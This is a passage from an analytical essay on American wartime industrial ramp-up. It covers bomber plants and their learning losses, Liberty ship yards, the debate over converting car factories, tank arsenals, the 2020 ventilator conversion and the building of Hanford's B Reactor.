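| North American, Dallas | B-24 | 18 | 34 | 54% | 11.21 | 0.64 |
| Douglas, Tulsa | B-24 | 23 | 43 | 47% | 9.91 | 0.54 |

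(The official acceptances for Dallas and Tulsa stop slightly short of 1,000 B-24s each, so their times to the 1,000th need some caution.)

Most of Ford's delay came before it had produced five aircraft. It took 23 months to make its fifth bomber, tying with Tulsa as the slowest of the eight plants compared here. It reached its 1,000th only 12 months later, and only San Diego went from the fifth to the 1,000th faster.

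The makers of the B-17 cooperated much more closely. In May 1941 Boeing, Douglas, Vega and the government set up a joint committee, which coordinated purchases of materials, production schedules, drawings and inspection standards. When Douglas, Vega or one of their suppliers found a simpler way to make a part, the committee recommended it to all three firms. Douglas and Vega, which were building Boeing's design, both eventually used less labour per pound than Boeing.

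Even a small loss of learning can make production start slowly, because hours fall so steeply over the first few dozen aircraft. Douglas lost only 12% of the learning, but its first B-17s still took about four times as many hours per pound as Boeing's did at that point. Boeing had built 1,073 B-17s by then, and Douglas started at roughly the level Boeing had reached with its 54th.

The B-24 plants had no such committee. Fort Worth still lost only 3%, because Consolidated ran it and sent managers and engineers there from San Diego. North American lost 54% at Dallas, where it depended on Ford for drawings. Ford was slow to pass on design changes, and North American found Ford's drawings so inadequate that it redrew them all, as Ford had done with Consolidated's. Douglas is the most useful comparison because it built both bombers. It lost 12% on the B-17 at Long Beach and 47% on the B-24 at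 Tulsa, which suggests that a firm's general experience mattered less than the help it got with the particular aircraft.

The makers of the B-29, a larger and more experimental bomber, also had a committee, but the three second sources still lost between 14% and 49% in the transfer. None got its hours below those of the lead plant at Wichita. The B-29's design was changing quickly, and five other companies supplied major sections. The average loss across all nine second sources of the three bombers was 36%. Johnstone finds almost the same average, 38%, for six aircraft components that firms have transferred in the past 30 years.

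Willow Run's loss of 106% means that its first bombers took slightly more labour per pound than Johnstone's estimate for the first one built at San Diego. Ford had rejected Consolidated's way of working, so it had little use for much of what Consolidated had learned at San Diego. Eight of the nine second sources, including Willow Run, eventually matched the hours the lead plant had needed at the same point on its curve, but Johnstone warns that they had runs of 500 to 8,000 aircraft. If Ford had built only 50 or 100 bombers, it would have gained almost none of the savings from its method, despite all the trouble it took.

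### Did the plant succeed?

*The Production Record* says that Ford began production later than most airframe makers and needed more help from them than it had first wanted, but still calls the plant of 1944–45 the "prime example of mass production of aircraft". In 1944 Willow Run supplied about a quarter of all American heavy bombers. When the need for B-24s fell, the government ended B-24 production at Fort Worth, Tulsa and Dallas, and in 1945 only Willow Run and San Diego still delivered them. This is some evidence that officials valued Ford's efficiency, though the three plants that stopped also had newer aircraft to build.

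Critics argue that Willow Run reached full output too late, when the Army Air Forces needed the longer-range B-29 instead. The acceptance figures support this criticism well. Willow Run and San Diego made nearly the same number of B-24s over the war, but San Diego had delivered 54% of its total by the end of 1943, and Willow Run only 19%. National acceptances of heavy bombers peaked at 1,509 in March 1944 and had fallen to 852 a month by December. Johnstone notes that Willow Run's output in March was already more than the air force could absorb in the field. Ford was preparing to make 650 B-24s a month that autumn when the government cut its orders.

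Calling the bombers that Ford delivered in early 1944 "too late" is still too strong, because the war in Europe went on until May 1945. Ford was also not far behind the better second sources. It reached its 1,000th bomber only three or four months later than Lockheed-Vega and Douglas at Long Beach, and in 1944 it built well over one and a half times as many bombers as those two plants' combined B-17 output. The stronger criticism is that Ford prepared for a longer production run than the war turned out to need, and much of its tooling would have paid for itself only if more bombers had been ordered. But Ford and the government made that choice in 1941, when neither could know how long the war would last.

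## Liberty ships and the emergency shipyards

By September 1942, when Ford delivered its first B-24, American yards had delivered 367 cargo ships that year, compared with 95 in all of 1941 and 53 in 1940, according to Time's *Technological Revolutionist*. Most of the increase came from the Liberty ship, a plain freighter 441 feet long that carried about 10,000 tons. Eighteen yards built 2,710 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945. Many of those yards were new, and most of their workers had never built a ship.

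### A simple ship with an old engine

The Liberty ship's design originated in Britain, which was losing freighters to German submarines faster than shipyards could replace them. In September 1940 a small group of British shipbuilders went to the United States with plans and the authority to order sixty ships, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. The plans were based on a cheap cargo steamer that a Sunderland firm had designed in 1939. The US Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding, adapted them to make the ship quicker and cheaper to build in American yards.

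For the Liberty ship, the commission chose the triple-expansion engine, an obsolete type in which steam pushes three pistons in turn. Shipowners in 1941 preferred steam turbines, which used less fuel, but turbines need precisely cut reduction gears, and the few companies that could make the gears were busy with warships. The triple-expansion engine weighed about 140 tons and drove the ship at only 11 knots. Eighteen companies eventually made it, and parts from one maker fitted engines from another.

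The commission also replaced much of the riveting with welding. Riveting had made up about a third of the labour cost of earlier designs. Welders could join plates without drilling and lining up rows of holes, and they could build large sections of the ship on the ground, turning the pieces to avoid working overhead. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the slipway (or "way"), the sloping berth where a yard assembles a hull before launching it.

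The design changed little once production started. Versions for carrying tanks, boxed aircraft, coal and oil kept the same basic dimensions. The commission could accept a slow, outdated ship because a freighter only had to carry cargo, whereas bomber makers kept changing their designs to keep up with enemy fighters.

Changing the ship design could disrupt production. In 1944 several yards switched from the Liberty to the faster Victory ship. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* reports that such changes sometimes meant laying workers off temporarily or moving them from building ships to rebuilding the ways.

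### From bare ground to twenty ships a month

The Pacific coast had almost no shipbuilding industry to expand, because large-scale construction there had practically disappeared and did not revive until about 1938 (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1944). The main newcomer was Henry Kaiser, who led a group of companies that had built dams. His inexperience with ships was less of a handicap because building this kind of shipyard was largely a construction job. The yards needed ways, piers, cranes and sheds, but few of the machine tools that delayed the aircraft plants, and they bought their engines from other firms.

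The Oregon Shipbuilding Corporation, Kaiser's first yard in Portland, went from a contract to its first finished ship in less than a year.

| Date | Event at the Oregon yard | Months since contract |
|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | Contract for the yard and its first ships | 0 |
| May 1941 | First keel laid | 4 |
| September 1941 | First launch | 8 |
| End of December 1941 | First delivery | 11 |
| 1942 | Twelve ships due in one month, from eleven ways | 12 to 23 |
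| Mid-1943 | A new ship from each way every 17 days | about 30 |

The figure of twelve ships in a month comes from a wartime report in Time, and the 17-day pace comes from Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog. If each of the eleven ways launched a ship every 17 days, together they would launch about 20 ships a month.

The average new aircraft plant took 18 months from the start of construction to produce its first aircraft, so the Oregon yard was much quicker to start delivering. How much sooner it reached full rate depends on what counts as full rate. The yard took less than two years to reach one ship a month from each slipway, but it kept getting faster after that and reached its best pace at about the age when an average aircraft plant reached full operation.

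Kaiser's yards at Richmond, near San Francisco, began with the British order. They launched their first ship, *Ocean Vanguard*, on 16 August 1941, about eight months after Britain signed the contract. The builders started on ships while the yards were still under construction, and finished some ships before the yards were complete.

Hiring took longer than building the shipways. Kaiser opened two more yards around Portland and Vancouver, Washington, in 1942. Shipyard employment in the area rose from 19,300 in December 1941 to 121,400 in June 1943, doubling every 6.8 months. Across the country, it rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to a peak of 1.72 million in December 1943, doubling about every 12.5 months. These Bureau of Labor Statistics figures include naval construction and repairs, so they can't be combined with merchant output to calculate the labour in each ship.

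### Output, building time and hours

Shipbuilders measure cargo ships in deadweight tons, the weight a ship can carry. Deliveries of merchant ships for each year were as follows.

| Year | Deadweight tons delivered | Doubling time since previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.63 million | |
| 1941 | 1.09 million | 15 months |
| 1942 | about 8 million | 4 months |
| 1943 | about 19 million | 10 months |
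| 1944 | about 16 million | output fell |

The fall in carrying capacity in 1944 is a little misleading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the ships delivered that year could carry about 3 million tons less than those delivered in 1943, but were slightly more numerous and weighed slightly more in total. Yards also delivered about 30% more tonnage of new naval vessels, while employment fell by 16% over the year.

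The first Liberty ships took about 230 days from laying the keel to delivery, and the very first, *Patrick Henry*, took 244. By 1943 the median had fallen to 39 days. West Coast yards in the First World War had averaged 309 days for a somewhat smaller ship. In the spring of 1943 the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore laid keel plates on the second day, had the upper deck in place by the 14th and was ready to launch on the 24th.

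The time each hull spent on the way mattered most, because a yard could not start another ship there until it launched the last one. A yard's maximum output is roughly

ships per month = 30 × number of ways / days each hull spends on a way

Naval Gazing reports that average time on the ways fell by 80% between the first and tenth rounds of ships in a given yard, so the same ways could produce five times as many hulls. *Patrick Henry* spent 150 days on the ways, and an 80% cut would reduce that to 30. This faster construction is a large part of why merchant shipbuilding could double in four months, when no yard could add workers or facilities that quickly.

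Labour per ship also fell, but by less than building time. The California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, needed 1.73 million hours of labour for its first Liberty ship and 406,000 for its fastest, three years later, according to a newsletter from ATD (2005), a training association. That is a 77% reduction, while the typical time from keel to delivery fell by about 83%, from 230 days to 39. The average for all Liberty ships was 592,000 hours of labour, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*.

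Building sections beforehand explains part of the difference, because it moves work off the slipway and so shortens the time from keel to delivery even if the total hours stay the same. Putting more people on each ship also shortens that time without changing the total hours. At 592,000 hours and 39 days, a ship needed the equivalent of about 1,900 people working eight-hour shifts every day, although many of them worked in the fabrication shops and some did their part before the keel was laid.

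### The *Robert E. Peary*

The *Robert E. Peary* was built faster than any other Liberty ship. Kaiser's second Richmond yard laid the keel on 8 November 1942 and launched the ship 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes later. The Maritime Commission took delivery on 15 November.

The timed build was a publicity stunt. Workers had already made and joined large sections of the hull before the keel was laid, which is when timing began. The yard also put far more people and equipment on the ship than it could spare for every hull. Much of the fitting-out remained after the launch.

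The *Peary* shows that, with enough preparation, a yard could assemble a ship's sections on the way in days. The ship was usable and stayed in service until the end of 1946. But it is poor evidence of how fast the yards could produce ships, because a yard could sustain that pace only if every workshop feeding the ways kept up. At the *Peary*'s pace, a yard with eleven ways would have launched about 71 ships a month, while the Oregon yard's best regular pace was around 20.

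### Steel plate becomes the limit

Each Liberty ship needed 2,725 tons of steel plate and 700 tons of other hull steel, so building ships faster on the ways required proportionately more plate. The Oregon yard used about 33,000 tons of plate a month when it built 12 ships a month, and would have used about 54,000 at 20 ships a month with the same number of ways. If it had built every ship as fast as the *Peary*, it would have needed over 190,000 tons a month.

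In 1943 the country's shipyards built three Liberty ships a day, which took about 3 million tons of steel plate a year. Warships, tanks, landing craft and new factories also needed plate, so steel companies rolled it in mills that had made thin sheet for cars. Kaiser borrowed government money in 1942 to build his own steel mill at Fontana, California, but it did not start rolling plate until 1943.

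In July 1942 the Maritime Commission cancelled an order for 200 Liberty ships from the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins, citing a shortage of steel. Higgins had already begun building a yard for them in New Orleans. The country had needed more slipways a year and a half earlier, but by this point another yard would mostly have taken steel plate from existing yards, which could use it sooner.

The bottleneck had moved because the yards had improved so much. Planners who calculated how many shipways they needed from the 1942 standard building time of 105 days would have ended up with far too many once the typical ship took 39 days. Practice did much less to ease the limit on steel, because each ship needed about the same amount of plate however skilled the shipbuilders became.

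### How much the shipbuilders learned

Economists have used the Liberty programme as a textbook case of learning by doing, the idea that people get better at a job by repeating it. The programme is unusually well suited to measuring a learning curve because eighteen yards built nearly the same ship hundreds of times, many with inexperienced workers, and the government recorded the hours worked.

Allan Searle published the first major study in the government's *Monthly Labor Review* in 1945. He found that labour hours per ship fell by roughly 12% to 24% each time the number of ships a yard had built doubled. If the fall was 20% per doubling, the hundredth ship would take about 23% of the labour of the first.

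That calculation assumes that all of the improvement came from experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives data that earlier researchers had lacked on each yard's investment in buildings and equipment and on the quality of the finished ships. Including the investment data changed the estimated rate of learning considerably. Workers had more cranes, workshops and welding equipment as the programme went on, so some of the apparent learning came from better equipment.

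A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that with each doubling of the number of ships built, hours per ship fall by 20% and equipment per worker rises by 30%. If a 10% rise in equipment saves about 3% of labour, the extra equipment accounts for a fall of about 8% per doubling, which leaves about 13% for learning. Because these reductions compound, the hundredth ship would take about 40% of the hours of the first through learning alone, compared with 23% when the extra equipment is included.

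In his 1997 draft with the same title, Thompson argued that more equipment per worker, lower quality and changes in production methods left almost nothing for learning to explain at Calship, one of the largest yards. In the published article, he concluded more cautiously that learning estimates are sensitive to the investment data, and that yards gained part of the measured productivity at the expense of quality. The cautious version is easier to believe. New equipment and growing experience arrived together, so the data can't separate their effects cleanly, and workers may have had to learn to use the equipment before it saved any labour.

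Researchers also disagree about how quickly the yards forgot what they had learned. Earlier studies reported that much of their experience wore off quickly, which seemed plausible given the constant turnover of workers. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) used the archive records to allow for changes in the kinds of ship each yard was building, and estimated a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero. If that is right, a yard could lose many of its workers and keep most of what it had learned, perhaps because the knowledge was in its layout, equipment and procedures. Mishina reached a similar view of Boeing's Seattle plant.

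Yards also learned from one another. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that these spillovers contributed significantly to productivity growth, and may have contributed more than each yard's own experience. Yet they also found that the spillover from one yard to another was small. The two findings sound contradictory until one counts the ships. Economists write a yard's effective experience as

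effective experience = own ships + θ × ships built by all other yards

where θ (theta) is the share of another yard's experience that carries over. Suppose eighteen yards have each built 150 ships and θ is only 0.1. Each yard has 150 ships' worth of its own experience and 255 from the other seventeen. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a yard could learn very little from each foreign hull and still learn more from the rest of the programme than from its own work.

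This supports giving many plants the same design in a crash programme. The benefit depends on how much of the experience carries over, which varied a lot between the bomber plants.

The yards were also unusual within American industry. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* shows that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell during the war. The yards could rapidly get better at building one standard ship while the economy overall used its labour and equipment less efficiently.

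### Cracked hulls

During the war, American merchant ships suffered nearly 1,500 significant brittle fractures, in which the steel cracked suddenly with little bending beforehand. Twelve ships, including three Liberty ships, broke in half without warning. One of the three, the *John P. Gaines*, sank on 24 November 1943, killing ten people.

Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge University, showed that the steel was a large part of why the hulls cracked. Below a certain temperature it changed from ductile (able to stretch before breaking) to brittle, and ships in the North Atlantic could get that cold. People had first blamed the yards, which were using new welders and working in a hurry.

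Older ships had used the same steel without the same trouble, because their builders riveted the plates together. A crack in a riveted hull usually stopped at the edge of a plate, but welding made the steel effectively continuous, so a crack could keep going. Cracks could start at weak points in the design, especially the square corners of the cargo hatches, which concentrated stress and sometimes coincided with a welded seam. Overloading and storms added to the strain. The Maritime Commission had the hatch corners altered and the hulls reinforced while production continued.

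Hurried work could still have made fractures more likely by leaving more small flaws, which could become long cracks in cold, brittle steel. A perfectly welded ship of the same steel could also crack, but Thompson's evidence concerns differences between ships. In his 1997 draft, he measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures, and he found that quality at Calship declined as output per worker rose.

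It is hard to say how much of the risk came from speed, because ships also differed in their routes, loads and weather, and the design changed as engineers responded to the cracks. Thompson's findings are good evidence that faster production reduced quality, but they don't show that slower production would have prevented most of the fractures.

Three Liberty ships were lost this way, about one in 900. Britain had needed the ships urgently enough to order sixty from yards that did not yet exist, and the Liberty's design life was only five years, so trading some quality for speed was probably worthwhile. But if the later ships were more likely to crack, part of the fall in hours came from building a slightly worse ship rather than from higher productivity.

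## Converting existing factories or building new ones

Henry Kaiser built his shipyards on bare ground because the Pacific coast had few existing yards to expand. Detroit had the world's largest car factories in 1940, and many of their machines stood idle for part of the year, but the government was paying for new aircraft plants on open land. People publicly debated that winter whether to refit the old factories instead. The country eventually converted existing factories as well as building new ones.

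### The Reuther plan

Walter Reuther, who led the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union, made the best-known case for conversion. Reuther (1940) claimed in *More Airplanes for Defense*, a radio address of 28 December, that the car industry could use its unused capacity to make 500 fighters a day. He thought it would need six months to prepare, compared with 18 months to two years for new plants.

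Reuther said the car industry used only half its maximum capacity over a year. Presses at the Fisher Body plant in Cleveland were idle half the time. Chevrolet's forge in Detroit could supply the forgings for 500 planes a day and still make enough for a million cars in the coming year. The Hupmobile factory in Detroit was unused, so workers could assemble engines there, and final assembly could take place in cheap hangars at nearby airports. He proposed that a board of officials, managers and union representatives survey the plants, divide one standard fighter into parts and assign each part to a factory with suitable machines. Carmakers would also postpone their new models, which would free skilled toolmakers to make dies and jigs for aircraft.

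In January 1941 the union's researchers listed the objections that had appeared in the press. Critics said the machines that made car engines would need complete reconstruction, because a car engine produced about 100 horsepower, while a combat aircraft engine produced well over 1,000 and had to be as light as possible. The car industry's forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, they said, but aircraft engine parts needed 40,000 pounds, and machining was only a small part of the work in an aircraft. They also said that aluminium was short and that the country needed bombers more than fighters. The union blamed the aluminium shortage on the people in charge of supply, which may have been fair but would not have produced more aluminium within six months.

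Making 500 fighters a day would also have needed about a million people working eight hours each, based on *Business Week*'s estimate of about 16,000 hours of labour per fighter. By the union's own figures a car took 189 hours, so each day's fighters would have needed as much labour as about 42,000 cars. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimated Labor Requirements for the Aircraft Industry* (1940) put the whole industry's workforce at 205,600 that October and allowed about 100 square feet of floor per airframe worker. At that ratio, a million workers would have needed about 100 million square feet. The main aircraft factories were expected to have 34 million after the expansions then planned.

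Reuther's figure for idle capacity also overstated how much could be used for aircraft. A press that is idle half the time, on nights or in slack seasons, is still needed for cars during the other half. Using it for both products means changing its dies repeatedly, and it can't be moved next to the other machines needed to make an aircraft part.

Some of the resistance to using car factories for aircraft production was commercial. Established aircraft companies feared new competitors, and until 1940 they persuaded the War Department not to place even small trial orders with car firms. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* also lists the carmakers' own reluctance and the cost of suddenly diverting them from cars and trucks as obstacles. As a result, the aircraft programme was using only a fraction of the car industry's potential capacity when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

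Later production figures suggest that Reuther's target was too high. The entire American industry delivered about 294 military aircraft a day in March 1944, its best month, though many of them were much heavier than a fighter. His six-month schedule also looks unrealistic, since Ford delivered its first bomber at Willow Run 18 months after construction began. But he was probably right about the toolmakers, because postponing new car models would have released some of the people best able to equip the aircraft plants.

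### What a car company could reuse

When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at its Rouge site in Dearborn, its existing tools could supply only about 10% of what the line needed, and it had to obtain the rest new. Aircraft engine parts had to be lighter and more exact than car engine parts, because a car engine of the time weighed almost seven pounds per horsepower, while an aircraft engine weighed one to two and often ran at full power. Ford's engineers had at first thought the job looked easy and the quality requirements excessive. Eventually, about 3,000 of the plant's roughly 15,500 workers did nothing but inspect.

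Ford's experience suggests that a highly productive factory can be hard to convert to another product. Car plants were productive partly because they used machines built for a single operation, such as drilling all the holes in an engine block at once. Such a machine has to be rebuilt when the block changes, whereas a general-purpose lathe can make many different parts.

The car industry did much of its aircraft work in new buildings. Ford built a new engine plant at Dearborn, and Chevrolet agreed to build two. Chrysler's Dodge division built an engine plant in Chicago that cost $173 million and had 6.4 million square feet, about as much as the whole American aircraft-engine industry occupied at the start of 1941. Car companies made roughly 56% of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines the country produced during the war. Their most useful assets were engineers and managers who had planned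 mass production before, and a large network of suppliers.

These new and expanded plants could start sooner than Reuther expected. He had predicted that Packard and Ford would not produce engines in their new factories until the autumn of 1942. Packard had its first Rolls-Royce Merlins running in August 1941, though making them in quantity took longer.

### After the last civilian cars

The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942. After that, a carmaker no longer gave up sales by converting its assembly lines, and its workers would be unemployed until it found something else to make.

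That same month, the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of a conference with trade journalists, made the case for using existing plants. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, argued that weapons made in 1942 were worth far more than weapons made in 1943, and that there was no time to install much new machinery. His colleague Philip Reed added that almost all the new machine tools of the scarcest kinds already had buyers. Officials therefore had to search the shops of industries that were closing down, sometimes combining machines from several companies into one working set.

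Very small businesses made some of the successful conversions described at the conference. A maker of orange squeezers had switched to gauges, a maker of hair curlers to aircraft clamps, and a fishnet mill to camouflage nets. The new products were simple or close to what the firm already made. By contrast, the laundry-machine industry had little capacity to convert, because military orders for laundry equipment alone equalled its normal peacetime output.

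Reed described two problems that a comparison of building times leaves out. While a plant retooled, most of its workers had nothing to do and might leave, so he favoured letting some firms continue peacetime production from materials in stock until the new work was ready. Experienced arms makers also had to teach the newcomers, and some had so many trainees from other companies that they asked whether they were supposed to train or produce.

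### Tanks from new and old plants

Chrysler's Detroit tank arsenal was one of the fastest new factories of the war. In the summer of 1940 William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who ran industrial production for the government, asked Chrysler to make tanks. Chrysler had idle space but wanted to keep it for cars. *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001) explains that a government-owned plant also protected the company from being left with a useless factory after the war.

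Chrysler's engineers had never seen a tank. They visited the Army's arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois, took home the blueprints of the newest model and built a full-size wooden copy in four and a half weeks. The Army signed a $21 million contract for the building and tools on 15 August, and workers began preparing the ground on 11 September. The Army then decided that model was obsolete, so engineers developed a larger tank, the M3, while builders worked through mud and snow on a structure of more than 1.1 million square feet. In late January, before the last wall was up, workers began moving in heavy machinery. A steam locomotive heated the building for several weeks until the building's own power plant was ready.

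The first tank moved under its own power on 11 April 1941, eight months after the contract. Only 230 hourly workers were at the plant that month. The plant shipped its 500th tank in early December and its 2,000th a year after the first. Deliveries reached a record 907 in December 1942 but averaged 551 a month in 1943.

Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, later said that the plant had never had all the machine tools and equipment its schedules called for. The first machinery moved in during late January, four and a half months after ground preparation began. An existing building could have saved at most that much time, and only if the tools and a settled tank design had been ready earlier.

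General Motors is a closer comparison, because its Fisher Body division made the same tank in an old plant and a new one. Jackson (2015), in *The Fisher Body Grand Blanc, MI Tank Arsenal in World War Two*, reports that builders broke ground on the new plant in Grand Blanc, Michigan, in January 1942. Fisher Body prepared all the tools, jigs and fixtures at its body plant in Flint, four and a half miles away, and set up a trial line there. That line finished four Sherman tanks in April and 16 more in May. The new plant began producing in July.

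Buick did much the same with aluminium cylinder heads for aircraft engines. According to an enthusiast's history, *buick wwii* (2008), Buick set up a temporary line in an empty iron foundry to train workers and supervisors while builders put up a new aluminium foundry. The engine plant needed the parts so badly that it took the trainees' test pieces as well.

| Plant | Start | First product | Months |
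|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit tank arsenal (new) | Contract, August 1940 | Tank, April 1941 | 8 |
| Grand Blanc tank plant (new) | Ground broken, January 1942 | Tank, July 1942 | 6 |
| Flint body plant (existing) | Ground broken at Grand Blanc, January 1942 | Tank, April 1942 | 3 |
| Buick aluminium foundry (new) | Ground broken, February 1942 | Engine part, July 1942 | 5 |

The old plant at Flint produced its first tanks about three months before the new one at Grand Blanc. But Flint had made only 20 by the end of May, while Fisher Body had built about 19,000 tanks and related vehicles by the end of the war. Grand Blanc could start quickly only after Flint had made the tools and worked out the process. Grand Blanc's six months are counted from groundbreaking and exclude that preparation, so the full time was longer.

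The Army picked several makers of steam locomotives, as well as car companies, to build tanks. One was Baldwin Locomotive Works (*Baldwin Locomotive Works in World War Two*, The American Automobile Industry in World War Two). Locomotive works already had cranes and machine shops for very heavy metal parts, so they probably had to replace less of their equipment than a car plant would.

The quickest conversion was at the Detroit arsenal, which switched from the M3 tank to the Sherman in July 1942. Bos and Talbot report that the switch did not interrupt production. The two tanks shared much of the lower hull and running gear, and the workers already knew how to build the M3.

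### Ventilators in 2020

In March 2020, American hospitals feared they would have far too few ventilators for COVID-19 patients. General Motors agreed to help Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle, mass-produce its portable ventilator. GM cleared space in an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and hired and trained workers to assemble the ventilators there.

The partners announced their cooperation on 20 March, and the federal government signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators on 8 April. The partners delivered the first ventilators in mid-April, about four weeks after the announcement, and completed the order around the end of August, an average of well over 6,000 a month. Ventec had previously made a few hundred a month at most.

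This was much faster than any of the wartime conversions, but the job was much easier. Ventec had a finished, approved design, a ventilator is small enough to assemble on a bench, and the Kokomo plant did not have to forge, cast or machine most of the parts. The main difficulty was getting those parts. The original machine had about 700, and a shortage of a single valve or sensor could stop assembly. GM found parts in volume through its buyers and suppliers, and the partners chose a simpler model that left out several of the original's functions and needed far fewer parts.

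Even so, the ventilators mostly arrived too late for the first wave of patients. Doctors had also learned to treat many people without them, so a large share of the order went into the national stockpile.

### Building and refitting times today

Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant now takes six to ten months. That is at least a year faster than their estimate for a new plant in most Western countries, but little or no faster than building one in China, which usually takes ten to twelve months and can take six to nine.

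For the Chinese figure, they rely on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which they say went from groundbreaking to trial car production in eight months. The interval may have been closer to nine, since Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and reported in October that it was building complete cars there on a trial basis. It delivered the first cars, to its own employees, at the end of December, almost a year after groundbreaking. Tesla already made the same car in California, and the Shanghai plant used many imported parts. Shanghai is still impressive, but six months would be very fast for a new car plant to start producing cars customers can use.

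Denain and Rivière's example of a refit is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they describe as having converted from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. This evidence is weaker because the work was still under way when they published their estimate in April 2026, so the eight to ten months described a planned shutdown. Ford announced the conversion in August 2025, ended production of the old models that December and scheduled the first electric pickup for 2027, so the time from announcement to first unit would be at least 16 months. Ford was also replacing one kind of road vehicle with another, which is easier than converting a car plant to make robots or aircraft engines.

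The six-to-ten-month range probably covers only the time a plant is closed, not the design work and tool orders before the closure or the climb to full output afterwards.

### When conversion is faster

An old building saves time only if the project would otherwise have been waiting for a new one. If design is finished and tool orders go out at the start, the times to first unit are roughly

new plant = max(B, T) + C

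conversion = max(E, T′) + C

where B is the time until a new building can take machines, E is the time to empty and alter an old one, and C is the time to install the machines and commission the line. T is the time to get every tool the new plant needs, and T′ is the same for the converted plant, which can reuse some of its own. The formula assumes that commissioning takes equally long in both.

Suppose tools take ten months to arrive and another four to install and commission, and that the old plant can be emptied in three months, or a new one built, while the tools are on order. If a new building takes 20 months, a new plant needs 24 months and a conversion needs 14. If the building takes only eight months, both need 14 and conversion saves no time. These numbers are invented, but they show why conversion can save much more time in a country that builds slowly.

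Reusing a few tools saves little time, because production can't start until the last essential tool arrives. Ford's 10% would have saved time only if it included the tools that took longest to obtain. A conversion also shortens C if experienced people stay and the new process resembles the old one, which is why BioNTech bought a working biotechnology plant at Marburg to make its COVID-19 vaccine.

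Conversion is therefore better when the new product uses similar materials, sizes and tolerances, and when most of the work is assembly or can be done on general-purpose machines. The plant should have enough power, floor strength and crane capacity, and people should be able to do without what it currently makes. A new plant is usually better when the product needs mostly special tools or an unusual building, or when output has to be far larger than the old site can hold. If the first few units are urgent but the final quantity is large, it makes sense to start a small line in an old plant while building the new one, as Fisher Body did.

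## The Manhattan Project's plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge

In 1942 the United States had no factory it could convert to make the material for an atomic bomb. Two materials seemed likely to work, but nobody had produced more than minute quantities of either. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate because it behaves chemically like the rest. Plutonium had to be made in a nuclear reactor, and no reactor had ever run. The Manhattan Project, the Army's secret programme to make the bomb, began building full-size plants for both materials in 1943. By August 1945 the plants had supplied enough for the test explosion in New Mexico and for the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

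### Why Groves skipped the pilot plants

Chemical companies usually test a new process in a laboratory, then in a small pilot plant, and only then at full size. Engineers use the pilot plant to find where the equipment leaks, corrodes or confuses its operators, while mistakes are still cheap to fix.

The science behind the bomb was very new. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's public account of the project, lists the main questions still open in the summer of 1940. Physicists did not know whether a chain reaction was possible at all, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, or whether they could get the other materials pure enough.

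General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command in September 1942, wanted decisions by the end of that year. The Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project 2010*, says he gave the Chicago reactor scientists one week to settle on a design because he thought even a wrong decision was better than none. Researchers were studying four ways to make bomb material at the time. On 12 November the committee overseeing the project cancelled the centrifuge, whose test models kept breaking, and moved the other three processes straight to full scale.

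DuPont, the chemical company Groves wanted for the plutonium work, had just advised that mass production by 1945 was possible under the best circumstances but unlikely. On 1 December 1942, Groves told it to start design and construction. The next day, Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt, while the production reactors would have to run at 250 million watts.

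### Hanford's B Reactor

In December 1942, Army and DuPont officers went looking for a remote site with plenty of water and electricity. They chose Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington state, where DuPont planned three nearly identical reactors, B, D and F. The dates below for B Reactor, the earliest of the three, come from the official history, the Department of Energy's *100 Area*, and Manhattan District (1946), the project's internal record.

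| Date | Event | Months since DuPont's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1942 | Groves tells DuPont to begin | 0 |
| December 1942 | Search party recommends Hanford | under 1 |
| 27 August 1943 | Work starts on the water-cooling plant | 9 |
| 4 October 1943 | DuPont releases the reactor drawings | 10 |
| February 1944 | Assembly of the reactor core begins | 14 |
| Mid-August 1944 | Construction complete | 20 |
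| 26–27 September 1944 | First criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) | 22 |
| 25 December 1944 | First irradiated fuel comes out | 25 |
| Early 1945 | Full rated power | about 26 |
| 2 February 1945 | First plutonium reaches the Los Alamos bomb laboratory | 26 |

Accounts differ on how long the reactor took to build because they count from different work on the site. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* dates the start of construction to 7 June 1943, almost 16 months before criticality. The National Park Service's *Hanford* dates it to October 1943, when DuPont staked out the reactor building, less than 12 months before criticality.

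DuPont saved time by building the parts of the plant it could size before the reactor design was ready. Once its engineers knew how much heat each reactor would give off, they could calculate how much cooling water it would need, so work on the pumps and basins began more than a month before they released the reactor drawings.

Hanford struggled to recruit and keep enough workers. It was a desert camp of tents and barracks, and many people left soon after they arrived. In the summer of 1943 DuPont was so short of labour and final blueprints that it stopped work on the chemical plants, which would extract plutonium from the used fuel, and moved their workers to B Reactor. By the end of the year, workers had dug only two large holes for the chemical plants. Better pay and recreation reduced turnover later in 1943, and Hanford's population reached 50,000 by the summer of 1944.

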